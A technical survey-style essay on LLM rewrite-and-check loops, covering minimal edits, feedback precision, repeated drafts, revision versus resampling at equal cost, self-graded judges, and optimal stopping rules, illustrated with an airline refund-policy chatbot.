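Editing only the faulty span leaves the rest of the text unchanged, which is safest when nothing else depends on that span. Suppose the airline's draft says "We will refund your hotel bill" and later adds "You will receive the money by bank transfer". Deleting the first sentence leaves a promise of payment in the second. A full rewrite can fix both sentences, but it may also change the ones that were correct. Starting again makes sense when the whole approach was wrong, such as a draft that answers a different question, but it discards everything the first draft got right and may introduce new faults.

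Models that rewrite a whole text tend to change more than they need to. In *When Models Edit Too Much*, Zhu, Lim and Kan (2026) inserted one or two small errors into each of 400 working programs, so they knew the smallest possible repair. One program needed a change to a single line, but GPT-5.4 deleted five lines and inserted 60, including input checks that the task did not require. Both repairs passed all five tests, so a loop that used those tests as its classifier would accept either.

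Across 50 combinations of model and settings, the unnecessary changes averaged roughly 20% of the program's length. When the researchers added an instruction to "keep as much of the original code as possible", this fell to 13%, and the share of programs that passed their tests rose by 2.3 percentage points. In an audit of 100 heavily edited repairs, the extra changes were unnecessary in 82% of the cases with a clear answer and were valid alternative fixes in the other 18%.

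Models overcorrect prose as well. *Adapting LLMs for Minimal-edit Grammatical Error Correction* (2025) traces the problem to training that favours fluent text, so models polish sentences that contain no error. *Larger Context Window, Fewer Overcorrections* (2026) limits the changes by giving the model a list of error types to correct. The airline could similarly tell its rewriter to change only statements about payment. Small unrequested changes matter more in a loop than in a single edit because they can accumulate over several rounds.

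Software can enforce such a limit instead of relying on the instruction. It can prompt the rewriter for a replacement sentence and insert that sentence into the old draft, or compare the two versions and flag changes outside the faulty passage.

If the rules are formal enough, software can repair a blocked action itself. *LEANGUARD* describes a search that tries a series of edits to the action and returns one only with a computer-checked proof that the policy allows the edited action. The proof holds only for the circumstances at the time of the search, so the system still runs the normal check on the edited action.

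### Rewriting with complete and correct feedback

When a rewrite fails, the feedback may have been poor or the rewriter may have failed to use it. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) ruled out poor feedback by using only requirements that ordinary software can check. After each draft, the software listed every remaining violation and used the same rules to determine whether the draft had succeeded.

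The researchers tested 19 models on three families of tasks, with 480 cases in each:

- **Exact length:** write a text with an exact number of words that includes certain words or phrases, usually about four.
- **Lexical:** use given words, in some cases at particular positions or at the ends of sentences.
- **Compositional:** write a given number of sentences while avoiding certain words or keeping each sentence within length limits.

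Each model wrote its own first draft and could then revise it up to eight times. In the length tasks, the feedback gave the current and target word counts, the number of words to add or remove, and any missing phrases. Average success across the three families ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%.

| Model | Exact length, first draft | Exact length, final | Lexical, final | Compositional, final | Average of final results |
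|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 5.2% | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 7.3% | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 3.5% | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.8% | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 0.2% | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

Hardly any first drafts had the exact length, so nearly all the success on the length tasks came from revision. The two strongest models almost always succeeded when the feedback was complete and correct. Other recent models did much worse. DeepSeek V4 Flash averaged 74.0% and Qwen3.7 Plus 69.0%, both slightly below the much older and smaller Llama 3.1 8B. Size was also a poor predictor of success. Qwen3 32B has four times as many parameters as Llama 3.1 8B and did about as well on the compositional tasks, but it succeeded on far fewer of the length tasks.

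Llama 3.1 8B's advantage came mostly from how it revised, rather than from having first drafts that were easier to repair. The researchers had Llama and three other small models revise identical drafts in 240 of the length cases. Llama succeeded with 85.4% of the drafts written by GLM-4 9B, while GLM itself succeeded with only 8.3% of them. Llama led by at least 42.5 percentage points in all six comparisons.

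To see how individual revisions went wrong, Jiang, Liu and colleagues asked ten models to add or remove between 1 and 50 words from fixed texts. They compared each requested change with the actual one and found several patterns:

- **No change:** Qwen3 30B-A3B's median edit left the word count unchanged for every tested request between removing 10 words and adding 20.
- **Over-correction and under-correction:** Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when the feedback asked for a cut, and add too few when it asked for more.
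- **Nearly correct edits:** Gemma 2 9B's median edit was close to the request in both directions. It still succeeded in only 29.6% of the length tasks, because a typical edit that is nearly right can still miss an exact target or lose a required phrase.

Instruction tuning raised the share of Llama 3.1 8B's edits that moved the word count in the right direction from 31% to 90%. In Qwen3 8B, it cut the share of edits that made the error larger from 47% to 14%, but raised the share that left the word count unchanged from 36% to 50%.

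The layout of the feedback also mattered. On 60 of the length cases, Llama succeeded 83.3% of the time with the standard message and 65.0% with a more structured one. Before putting a rewriter into a loop, a company can run a similar test by trying several versions of the rejection message on drafts with known faults.

Success in this study meant meeting the formal requirements. The rules did not test whether the text was accurate or pleasant to read, so a model could have succeeded by adding filler.

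### When the rewriter repeats itself

In most failed runs, the rewriter returned an exact copy of an earlier rejected draft. This recurrence happened in 85% of the failed length runs, 79% of the lexical runs that failed and 90% of the compositional ones. Between 49% and 71% of failed runs, depending on the task family, ended with three identical drafts.

Early repetition predicted later failure. Among length runs that were still failing after four revisions, the estimated odds of later success were about 5% as high when every revision had been a repeat as when none had. The estimate adjusts for how far the draft was from its target, but it doesn't show that repetition causes failure. Both may happen because the model cannot handle the case.

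More rounds rarely helped. The researchers continued 144 failed runs for up to 32 revisions, and only 12 succeeded, 10 of them with Llama 3.1 8B. Another 19 stopped because the conversation had become too long for the model.

The open models ran without deliberate randomness, which makes exact copies more likely. But when the researchers added randomness to three models on 60 cases, it had no consistent effect on success.

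A model may also repeat itself because it copies the old drafts in its prompt. To test this, the researchers took 83 runs in which Llama had repeated itself and 120 in which GLM had, and continued each run twice, once with the full conversation and once with only the task, the current draft and the latest feedback. Removing the earlier conversation raised the chance that the next draft was new by 42 percentage points for Llama and 49 for GLM. Final success rose much less, from 9 to 18 of the 83 Llama runs and from 4 to 10 of the 120 GLM runs.

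The effect was less predictable in 868 further runs with other models and tasks. In some combinations, removing the history made a new draft less likely, by as much as 61 percentage points. This is partly because, if the first rewrite is identical to the first draft, removing the history recreates the prompt that produced the copy. Excluding these cases turned some of the negative effects positive. Final success changed little in eight of the nine combinations, and the ninth had only 11 runs.

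*Feedback Friction* reports a similar limit. Jiang, Zhang and colleagues had models generate 25 answers at a time and, where possible, discarded those the model had already tried. This raised accuracy, but the models still fell short of what they could have achieved by following all the feedback.

Software can detect an exact copy by comparing each draft with the earlier ones, which takes very little compute. When a draft is a copy, sending the same message again is unlikely to help. Clearing the history may produce a new draft, but switching to a different rewriter looks more promising, because Llama often repaired drafts that GLM could not.

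### Faults that a rewriter can and cannot fix

Some faults remain because the rewriter lacks the information needed to fix them. In the RAIL Guard study, Verma and colleagues used an evaluator that scored answers on eight qualities. Rewriting improved the scores for fairness, safety, reliability, privacy and user impact, so they called these fixable. They called transparency, accountability and inclusivity structural, because between 82% and 93% of all the answers failed on each of them and rewriting did not help.

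The split changes the comparison between resampling and rewriting:

| Method | Reached the threshold on all eight qualities | Reached it on the five fixable ones | Usefulness, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Resampling without feedback | 49.1% | 79.8% | 4.74 |
| Repair by the original model, with feedback | 60.3% | 86.6% | 4.78 |
| Rewriting by a dedicated model, with feedback | 96.9% | 96.9% | 3.65 |

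The dedicated rewriter's gains came with a 22.3% loss of usefulness, which the original model avoided when it made the repairs itself. On the fixable qualities, however, the original model's repairs beat resampling by only about seven percentage points, so most of those failures did not need feedback.

The evaluator that guided the rewrites also produced all the success rates in the table. GPT-5.2, which judged usefulness, was one of the four models that wrote the original answers. No human raters checked either set of scores.

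None of the methods raised the scores for the structural qualities, and accountability got worse. The dedicated rewriter still reached 96.9% on all eight qualities, presumably because the threshold applied to the overall score and gains on the other five were large enough to compensate. An answer could therefore pass with some of its original faults uncorrected.

Verma and colleagues argue that language models do not naturally provide things like sources and audit trails. But if 93% of answers fail on transparency, the evaluator may instead have been too demanding, requiring things that many answers don't need.

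The distinction is useful even if the evaluator put the boundary in the wrong place. The airline's rewriter needs only the draft and the rule to remove a promise of a refund, but it can cite the refund policy only if the prompt contains it. If told to cite a source it doesn't have, the rewriter may invent one.

These faults need a different response. The researchers suggest having the system look up documents so that the model has sources to cite, and stating that an AI wrote the answer. Software could add that statement as a fixed sentence, without a rewrite.

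### A vague rejection and a precise one

Suppose the airline's chatbot drafts this reply:

> I'm sorry that we cancelled your flight. We will refund your hotel bill within ten days. Please send us the receipt through the claims form.

A vague rejection might be:

> This reply breaks our refund policy. Please fix it.

The rewriter could respond with "I'm sorry that we cancelled your flight, but I cannot discuss refunds." This follows the policy, but it leaves out the claims form and doesn't tell the customer what to do next. The rewriter could also write "We will cover your hotel bill within ten days", which avoids the word "refund" but makes the same promise.

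A precise rejection would be:

> The sentence "We will refund your hotel bill within ten days" promises a payment and a deadline, but only staff can approve payments. Replace it with a statement that staff will decide after they receive the receipt. Keep the apology and the request to use the claims form. Do not add amounts or dates.

The rewriter can now make a small change: "I'm sorry that we cancelled your flight. Please send us the receipt through the claims form, and our staff will then decide whether we can pay your hotel bill." The next check can also use the rejection message to test the new reply, which should still contain the apology and mention the claims form, and should not contain a date or an amount.

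A wrong message can do more damage when it is precise than when it is vague. Stechly and colleagues found that when GPT-4 criticised solutions to graph-colouring puzzles, it often referred to connections that did not exist. A rewriter that followed such criticism would change something correct. Requiring the judge to quote the faulty words offers some protection, because software can confirm that they appear in the draft before the rewrite begins. This check would catch an invented quotation, but not a judge that misclassifies "I cannot promise a refund" as a promise.

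## When rewriting improves quality: comparisons with a single draft and with resampling

Each round of rewriting adds model calls and waiting time. Testing whether the loop improves the airline's replies requires comparing them with what the same model could produce without it.

### What a fair test needs

Rewriting should first be compared with a single draft from a good prompt. *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang, Chen et al., 2023) reran a task from *Self-Refine* in which a model writes text containing a list of given concepts. With the original prompts, revision raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1, but the feedback prompt described the task more fully than the first prompt did. When the researchers moved that information into the first prompt, a single draft scored 81.8, and revision lowered the score to 75.1. The airline would make the same mistake if it gave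 its refund rule to the judge but not to the generator.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) survey research up to May 2024 in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and turn this into a general rule that the first draft should have access to everything the correction step can use. A loop that searches the web only when it revises breaks this rule, because the model could have searched before writing. Running a drafted program and using the error message to revise it is consistent with the rule, because there is nothing to run until a draft exists.

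The loop should also be compared with a method that uses the same number of model calls. *Sample More, Reflect Less* (2026) points out that *Self-Refine* with three rounds of criticism takes seven calls, so an improvement over the first draft may come from the six extra calls rather than from the criticism. A fair comparison uses all seven calls to generate independent answers and returns the most common one, a method called majority voting or self-consistency. Voting works with any number of answers, so it gives a curve of accuracy against model calls. A loop is worth using only if its accuracy is above that curve for the same number of calls. Voting needs answers that software can match, such as numbers, so the nearest equivalent for the airline's replies is to resample and use the same classifier to choose a reply.

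The results should come from a held-out judge (an evaluator not used in the loop) or from comparing outputs with known correct answers that are not available to the loop.

Finally, the test has to count the good drafts that the rewriter spoils. Let g again be the share of first drafts that are good. Let r be the chance that a rewrite repairs a bad draft, and b the chance that it breaks a good one. As before, the classifier accepts good drafts with probability s and bad ones with probability f, and only rejected drafts go to the rewriter. One round then changes the share of good outputs as follows:

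```
rewrite every draft:            (1 - g)r - gb
rewrite only rejected drafts:   (1 - g)(1 - f)r - g(1 - s)b
```

Suppose 90% of drafts are good, and the rewriter repairs 30% of bad drafts and breaks 20% of good ones. Rewriting every draft lowers the share of good outputs by 15 percentage points. If a classifier flags 95% of bad drafts (s = 0.95) and 10% of good ones (f = 0.10), rewriting only the flagged drafts raises that share by 1.05 points. Rewriting helps less as first drafts improve, because there are fewer bad drafts to repair and more good ones to break.

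### Feedback that the model produces alone

Huang and colleagues had models answer questions, review their own answers and then answer again, for up to two rounds. In one version, the software checked each answer against the correct one and stopped the loop as soon as they matched. In the other, the model itself decided whether to keep its answer.

| Model and questions | First answer | Final answer, software stops at the correct one | Final answer, model decides |
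|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, school mathematics | 75.9% | 84.3% | 74.7% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 89.7% | 41.8% |
| GPT-4, school mathematics | 95.5% | 97.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 85.5% | 80.0% |

Earlier studies, including *Reflexion*, had reported gains from loops that used the correct answers in this way. Kamoi and colleagues call such tests unrealistic, because a system that already has the answer doesn't need a model to find it. The gains also may not reflect good revision. The common-sense questions have five options, so after a wrong answer, two different random guesses among the other four would fix half of the mistakes on average. This would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% in the table.

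Without access to the correct answers, the models often replaced right answers with wrong ones. GPT-4 started at 95.5% on the mathematics problems. At that level, rewriting every answer raises accuracy only if the model is more than 21 times as likely to correct a wrong answer as to spoil a right one (0.955/0.045). The wording of the review prompt affected the results, but none of the three prompts that Huang and colleagues tried on GPT-4 Turbo improved accuracy. The least harmful prompt lowered accuracy by half a percentage point on each set of questions.

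Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that prompted models could correct themselves on general tasks. The exceptions included tasks whose answers have several parts that the model can check one at a time. Training a model on large amounts of correction data also helped.

Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer, might do better because they often check their own steps. *RefineBench* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested 34 models on 1,000 problems in 11 fields, including law, mathematics and the humanities. Each problem had a checklist of about ten yes-or-no criteria, and a response passed only if GPT-4.1 judged that it met all of them. The models could revise up to four times and decide when to stop.

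Among the 11 proprietary reasoning models, changes in pass rate ranged from a loss of 0.8 percentage points to a gain of 2.6. GPT-5 went from 27.5% to 29.1%. Most of the first responses had failed, but the models repaired very little. Some did better in one field, such as Claude Opus 4.1, which gained 7.8 points on law questions. DeepSeek-R1 wrote 69.7% less reasoning after its first response, and its later reasoning mostly confirmed what it had already written. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may be better at finding their own mistakes.

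### Feedback that brings new information

Lee and colleagues also tried giving the models information they lacked. In one version, the model received the whole checklist after its first response. In another, it was told after each round which criteria it had failed.

| Model | First response | Fifth, no feedback | Fifth, with the whole checklist | Fifth, with the failed criteria |
|---|---|---|---|---|
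| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 29.5% | 31.3% | 75.8% | 94.7% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 4.7% | 4.6% | 48.2% | 69.7% |

The models could clearly revise when given the evaluator's criteria. But the evaluator scored the final responses on the same criteria, so the last column measures how well a model meets them, and the responses may not have improved in any other way. The checklist result also breaks the rule about first drafts, because the model wrote its first response without the checklist. Gemini might have done nearly as well in one draft if the first prompt had included it.

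When the researchers revealed only half of the criteria, the models met most of those and made little progress on the rest.

A cleaner comparison allows one rewrite in each condition and varies only the feedback. Don-Yehiya and colleagues ran this comparison on 1,000 naturalistic cases as well as on their deliberately damaged answers. Outside feedback raised the share of problems solved from 70% to 89% for the large model and from 26% to 53% for the small one.

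*Feedback Friction* allows a similar comparison over ten attempts. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, Llama 4 Maverick reached 73.3% accuracy when it received explanations of its mistakes, 26.7 percentage points more than when it learned only that its answer was wrong. The number of attempts was the same, so the gain came from the content of the feedback. However, the explanations came from a model that could see the correct solution, which few live systems have. The loop also revised only wrong answers, so accuracy could not fall.

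Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking began at about 50% on AIME, well ahead of the other models, but it too levelled off below what the feedback should have allowed. Jiang and colleagues found no clear link between this plateau and the models' confidence, their familiarity with the subject or the number of reasoning steps. Different models got stuck on different questions, which is another reason to pass a stuck case to a different rewriter.

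### Rewriting and resampling at equal cost

Even with useful feedback, rewriting may be no better than a fresh attempt. When the feedback comes from the model itself, resampling has usually worked better. Huang and colleagues tested a "debate" in which three copies of GPT-3.5 read and criticised each other's answers. After nine responses, the debate solved 83.0% of the school mathematics problems, while a majority vote among nine independent answers solved 88.2%. *Sample More, Reflect Less* reports that, in models with 1.5 to 7 billion parameters, *Self-Refine* and *Reflexion* also did worse than repeated sampling with the same amount of compute.

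Resampling can solve more problems than revision even when the feedback comes from running the program. *InteractBench* (2026) tests models on competitive programming problems in which the program must request information it isn't given at the start. For stronger models, five rounds of revision with execution feedback solved more problems than one attempt, but fewer than five independent attempts. Revision removed many compilation errors and violations of the rules for exchanging messages, but a program without these errors can still use the wrong method. In that case, a fresh attempt may be more useful than another repair. Putting a solved example in the prompt also did better than revision.

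*RubricRefine* (2026) reports the opposite result for AI agents that write calls to software tools. Before the system ran each draft, a judge checked it against a list of requirements. A single rewrite based on the judge's objections raised the success rate by an average of 17 percentage points across four OpenAI models. Further rewrites added almost nothing. Drawing four extra samples and choosing among them with the same list raised the success rate less and cost more. A faulty tool call may need only one small correction, which the judge can specify, whereas a fresh sample may introduce a new fault.

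Several recent methods combine rewriting with resampling. *Adaptive Replay Refinement* (2026) revises an answer until it stops changing, then uses the remaining compute to draw a new sample. At equal compute, it matched majority voting on three of five mathematics benchmarks. In *Refining Over Resampling* (2026), a model draws several answers and corrects each one before combining them. This method used compute most efficiently with smaller models, but for some models and numbers of rounds the corrections did more harm than good.

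*CoRefine* (2026) uses the model's confidence to decide whether to run another round, and needed only 1.4 to 4.8 rounds on average. The majority vote it was compared with always used its full number of samples, even on easy problems. Some of the saving therefore comes from stopping early, which a voting system could also do.

These results fit the earlier advice to start again only when the whole approach is wrong. But the airline's replies have little in common with competitive programming or tool calls, so the company would still need to run a trial on real replies.

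### Rewrites that break working drafts

McAndrews (2026), in *Feedback Over Form*, measured both repairs and breakages in loops built from small models of 1 to 3 billion parameters. One model wrote a program, software ran the tests, and a second model revised the program using the error message. In one run on 164 programming problems, a small Qwen model wrote the drafts and Llama 3.2 3B revised them:

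| | First draft | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Problems solved so far, if the loop stops at the first pass | 69 | 91 | 98 | 99 |
| Repairs minus breakages in each round, if every program must be rewritten | | -6 | -7 | -22 |

With stopping, the model solved 22 more problems in the first round. If the forced version made the same 22 repairs, it must also have broken 28 working programs. Over all three rounds, it broke 43 of the 69 programs that had worked at the start. A model trained specifically on code broke a smaller share, 19 of 132.

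The rewriter was good at correcting faults that the error message identified, such as an undefined name. On this set of problems, it fixed 50% to 67% of those errors, depending on the models. When a test reported only that the program had returned the wrong value, it fixed 4% to 24%.

Two features of the study limit its conclusions. The tests that stopped the loop also determined the score, so the classifier made no mistakes by that measure. Each round also gave the system another attempt, but McAndrews did not compare revision with fresh attempts checked by the same tests. A better generator helped much more than the loop. The model trained on code solved 81.5% of the problems in one draft, while Llama 3.2 3B solved 57.3% even with three rounds of revision.

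*Reflective Reasoning for SQL Generation* (Mohr, Gandarela and colleagues, 2026) studies a loop that generates database queries in SQL without access to the benchmark's reference answers, which determine the final score. Software checks that each query runs, and a language model checks that it answers the question.

Most of the gain came by the third round. On the Spider benchmark, accuracy rose from 72.4% to 89.5% for a 32-billion-parameter version of DeepSeek-R1 and from 59.5% to 78.4% for Qwen3-8B. The strongest models then stayed level or slipped slightly, while Qwen3-8B and Llama 3.1 8B lost 5 to 8 percentage points by the sixth round. In some cases, an early revision introduced a made-up table or condition, and later revisions built on it instead of removing it.

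The loop stopped as soon as a query passed both checks, so some of the lost queries were probably correct ones that the checks had rejected. Some may also have been lost because the system revises the instructions for a stage of query writing as well as the query, so a change meant to fix one query could damage others. Mohr and colleagues compared the system with other prompting methods but not with resampling using the same amount of compute.

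### Separating feedback from luck

*TFRBench* (Ahamed, Parmar and colleagues, 2026) attributes a rising success rate to feedback between rounds. It used a loop to produce written reasoning for forecasts of quantities such as solar power output. In each round, a model writes several candidate lines of reasoning, a second step turns each into a forecast, and the system keeps the best candidate. If its forecast fails, a model writes advice for the next round. On the solar data, the success rate was 39.1% with one round, 70.4% with three and 88.0% with six. The researchers argue that luck would have made the rate oscillate or level off early.

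But under their definition of success, the success rate would rise with more rounds even if the feedback were useless. A forecast succeeds if its error is lower than that of a simple method that repeats the last seasonal cycle. The system calculates the error from the real future values, uses it to help choose the best candidate, and stops when a candidate succeeds. A case therefore counts as solved if any round produces a successful forecast, and each extra round gives the system another chance to produce one.

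If each case had a 39.1% chance of success in every round, independent retries would solve 77% within three rounds (1 - 0.609^3) and 95% within six (1 - 0.609^6). The reported rates were lower, as would be expected if some cases were harder than others. For example, if 30% of cases succeeded with probability 70.6% in each round and the other 70% with probability 25.6%, retries without feedback would solve 39.1%, 70.4% and 88.1% within one, three and six rounds, almost exactly the reported figures.

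These probabilities were chosen to fit, so the match is not evidence that the feedback did nothing. The fit is also imperfect, since the model predicts a gain of 5.6 percentage points between the fourth and fifth rounds and the reported gain was 1.8. But the researchers ran each number of rounds separately, so some irregularity is normal. We cannot tell from the success rates alone whether the gains came from feedback or luck.

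Ahamed and colleagues also show the average error falling over three rounds, but they include only cases that improved between the first and third rounds, so a fall was guaranteed. A better control would run the same loop without the advice, or with advice written for a different case. If the loop solved more cases with the real advice, using the same number of candidates, the content of the advice would explain the difference.

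### When the judge measures its own loop

*REFINE* (Fawzi, Neshaei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes feedback reports on students' proofs in a discrete mathematics course at EPFL, a Swiss university. A judge checks each report against a rubric, with criteria such as whether it diagnoses the student's work correctly and recommends a suitable next step. The generator then rewrites the parts that fail. In tests on 177 existing student solutions, the loop continued until the judge approved every part or 20 rounds had passed. All of GPT-5's reports met every criterion by the sixth round, and all of Qwen3-30B's did by the fifth.

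The judge that controlled the loop also produced these scores, so a score of 100% means only that it eventually approved every report. A judge that approved reports at random half the time would approve 98% of them within six checks (1 - 0.5^6), even if the rewriter changed nothing.

Two experts rated 25 reports, and the real judge's agreement with them averaged 0.95 on a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. Agreement was lowest, at 0.77, on whether the recommended next step was correct. The same criterion kept the reports of an 8-billion-parameter model from reaching 100% in 20 rounds, so the loop kept returning to the criterion on which the judge was least reliable. High agreement on a random sample is also weak evidence about reports that passed only after several rejections, where false acceptances are most likely.

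In the classroom, 39 students used a version that allowed one rewrite, aimed at the correctness of the diagnosis and the next step. The judge approved more than 93% of the reports on each of these criteria, and the students rated the feedback's correctness 4.1 out of 5 on average. Fawzi and colleagues did not measure whether the students learned more. Two experiments could test the effect of the rewriting itself. Experts could compare first and final reports without knowing which was which. Half of the students could also receive the first report and the other half the final one, before everyone attempted a new proof.

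## When to stop: caps, thresholds and convergence tests

The stopping rule affects a loop's cost and waiting time. It also affects quality, because a later draft can be worse than an earlier one.

### Six stopping rules

| Rule | What the software must know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed cap | The number of attempts so far | Wastes rounds on easy requests and cuts hard ones short |
| First acceptance | The latest verdict | One false acceptance ends the loop |
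| Score threshold | The latest score | Some requests never reach the threshold |
| No further gain | The latest score and earlier ones | One unlucky score can end the loop too early |
| Text no longer changing | The last two or three drafts | The text can settle while it is still wrong |
| Repeated draft | Every earlier draft | A copy with one changed word escapes detection |

The first four rules need progressively more information from the classifier. The last two need only the drafts, so they also work when the classifier is slow or expensive. Most systems combine several rules, and they always need a cap because it is the only one of the six that guarantees the loop will stop.

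The airline's loop uses the first-acceptance rule, whose effect depends heavily on how strict the classifier is. *ATLAS* (2026) reports that a version of *Self-Refine* with this rule stopped after one check on most questions because the model approved its own first draft. In contrast, *Semantic Early-Stopping for Iterative LLM Agent Loops* (Shrivastava, 2026) reports that the critic's approval ended no run before the cap of six rounds. Before relying on this rule, a company should check how often its classifier accepts a first draft. If the rate is close to 0% or 100%, the loop is in effect running a fixed number of rounds.

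A higher cap also lets more false acceptances through, so an operator cannot choose it on cost alone.

### What the loop returns

When the loop stops without accepting a draft, the system can return the last draft or the best one so far, refuse, or pass the case to a person.

Returning the last draft, as *Self-Refine* does, doesn't require scoring drafts or storing earlier ones, but if the final rewrite makes a good draft worse, the user gets the worse version.

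Keeping the best draft so far removes that risk if the scores are right. A failed attempt then takes time and money but cannot make the result worse, so the decision to continue depends only on whether the possible improvement justifies another attempt. If the loop returns its last draft instead, that decision must also account for a possible loss of quality.

The best draft so far may still be unacceptable. If all five of the airline's drafts promise a refund, so does the one with the highest score. Returning the best draft works for qualities that come in degrees, such as clarity. For rules that a reply must not break, the system should choose only among drafts that comply, and refuse or call an employee if there are none.

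### When another attempt is worth its cost

If the loop keeps its best draft, it should continue only while the expected gain from another attempt exceeds the cost of that attempt. Suppose that scores run from 0 to 1, that each attempt costs the equivalent of 0.02 points, and that each new draft's score is drawn independently and uniformly from the full range.

If the best score so far is x, a new draft beats it with probability 1 - x. When it does, it lands on average halfway between x and 1, an improvement of (1 - x)/2. Multiplying the two gives the expected gain:

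```
expected gain = (1 - x) × (1 - x)/2 = (1 - x)²/2

continue while (1 - x)²/2 > 0.02
               1 - x      > 0.2
               x          < 0.8
```

Another attempt raises a score of 0.5 by 0.125 on average, more than six times the gain needed to justify the attempt. It raises a score of 0.9 by only 0.005, a quarter of the gain needed. The loop should therefore stop once the score reaches 0.8.

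The calculation only needs to consider the next attempt here. The best score never falls, so the expected gain from another attempt never rises, and if the next attempt isn't worth making, no later one will be.

*Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) gives the general result. If each attempt deducts c from the score, the threshold is 1 - √(2c) and the loop makes 1/√(2c) attempts on average. In the example, the loop averages five attempts and a final score of 0.9, or 0.80 after the deduction of 0.10. A loop with a fixed number of attempts does best with six, which leaves only 0.737 after deductions. It would need nine attempts to reach an average score of 0.9 before deductions.

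When attempts are capped, a loop does better if it keeps its best draft. With at most five attempts, such a loop should still keep its threshold at 0.8 throughout. In a third of cases no draft reaches 0.8, and the best of the five then scores 0.67 on average, while the last scores 0.40. A loop that can return only its latest draft should lower its threshold as the attempts run out, because it has fewer chances left to produce a draft as good. Its best thresholds for the first four attempts are 0.70, 0.66, 0.60 and 0.48, and it must accept the fifth draft whatever its score. After the deduction for each attempt, it averages 0.722, compared with 0.756 for the loop that keeps its best draft.

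When to stop also depends on the value of the fallback. Suppose that passing a case to an employee is worth 0.7 after subtracting the employee's time. The threshold stays at 0.8, but if the attempts run out with a best score of 0.6, the system should hand the case over. If the employee's answer is worth 0.85, the system shouldn't make even a first draft, because the draft's expected gain over the employee's answer is only 0.011.

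### Unknown scores and slow responses

The example takes the distribution of scores as given, but a real system has to estimate it. *Optimal Stopping vs Best-of-N for Inference Time Optimization* (Kalayci, Raman and Dughmi, 2025) treats the decision about when to stop as a version of Pandora's Box, a problem the economist Martin Weitzman solved in the 1970s. In that problem, someone pays to open boxes containing unknown rewards and may keep only the best reward found. The solution is the rule above, with the threshold set where the expected gain from opening another box equals the price of opening it.

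The method estimates the threshold while the loop runs. After each draft, it calculates the highest plausible threshold given the scores so far, and it stops when the best score exceeds that estimate. With only a few scores, the estimate is high, so the loop keeps sampling. On two collections of chatbot prompts, the method matched the scores of a fixed number of attempts with 15% to 35% fewer generations.

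Raw scores are hard to use for this purpose because a score of 3 may be excellent for one prompt and poor for another. Jacobson and colleagues replace each score with its rank among the drafts the model would write for the same prompt, so a draft that beats 80% of them gets 0.8. If ties are rare, these ranks are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the worked example applies to many real scores. But a rank only compares drafts with each other. If nearly all the airline's drafts for a simple question are good, moving from the 50th to the 80th percentile does little for the customer. If they all promise refunds, even a draft at the 99th percentile is unacceptable.

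Waiting time can matter more than computing costs in a live chat. If a busy server raises the combined penalty for waiting and computing from 0.02 to 0.08 per attempt, the threshold falls from 0.8 to 0.6 and the average number of attempts from 5 to 2.5. Generating drafts one at a time is also slower than generating several at once. Jacobson and colleagues therefore generate one batch of drafts, measure how long it took, and generate a second only if the likely improvement justifies the likely wait.

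The tests used real scores and simulated delays. With no penalty for waiting, the method needed 10% fewer generations than a fixed batch of 40 to reach the same quality. Given each prompt's score distribution, it would have needed 25% fewer, and drafting one at a time with that information would have needed almost 49% fewer. When waiting was penalized, accounting for the measured delay saved up to 18 percentage points more than ignoring it. The benefit was greatest when delays grew in proportion to batch size and almost absent in some other simulations.

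### One threshold for every round of rewriting

When a model rewrites a draft, the chance of improvement can depend on how good the current draft is. *Optimal Stopping of Self-Refining Foundation Models* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) extends the threshold rule to this case.

Let x be the best score so far, g(x) the value of stopping with it, and c the cost of another round. Let V(k, x) be the value of being in round k with score x, assuming that the loop makes the best choice from then on. The Bellman equation, a standard tool for decisions made in stages, is:

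```
V(k, x) = max( g(x),  -c + E[ V(k+1, x') ] )
```

Here x' is the best score after the next rewrite, and E means the average over its possible values. The equation compares stopping now with paying for one more rewrite and then deciding again whether to stop. The loop has to stop at the cap, so V equals g(x) there. The software can then work backwards from the cap to the first round.

Hammar and colleagues assume that a better draft leads to a next draft at least as good as the one a worse draft would lead to (monotonicity). They also assume that the improvement from a rewrite does not grow as the score rises (diminishing returns).

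Diminishing returns imply that each round has a threshold score at which the loop should stop, because continuing has less benefit as the score rises. This threshold is the same in every round before the cap, even though earlier rounds leave more chances to improve. Suppose the current draft is good enough to stop in the next round. Because the loop keeps its best draft, it will stop then whatever the rewrite produces. The choice now is therefore between stopping and doing one more rewrite, which is the same choice the loop would face with that draft one round later.

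The researchers tested the rule on EffiBench, a set of programming tasks that measures efficiency. A program that failed its tests scored 0, and one that passed scored higher if it ran faster and used less memory. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and GPT-5.1 Codex Mini each revised their programs for ten rounds on 50 tasks. Most of the improvement came within the first three or four rounds, but every round added between a quarter of a cent and one cent to the cost.

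They used these runs to estimate how scores change, then calculated thresholds for four assumptions about how much a better program is worth. On 50 new tasks, again with at most ten rounds, the threshold rule had a higher average value after costs than any fixed number of rounds from one to six and an earlier adaptive method. This held in all 12 combinations of model and program value. The best fixed number of rounds was small when quality was worth little compared with cost, and it rose as quality became more valuable.

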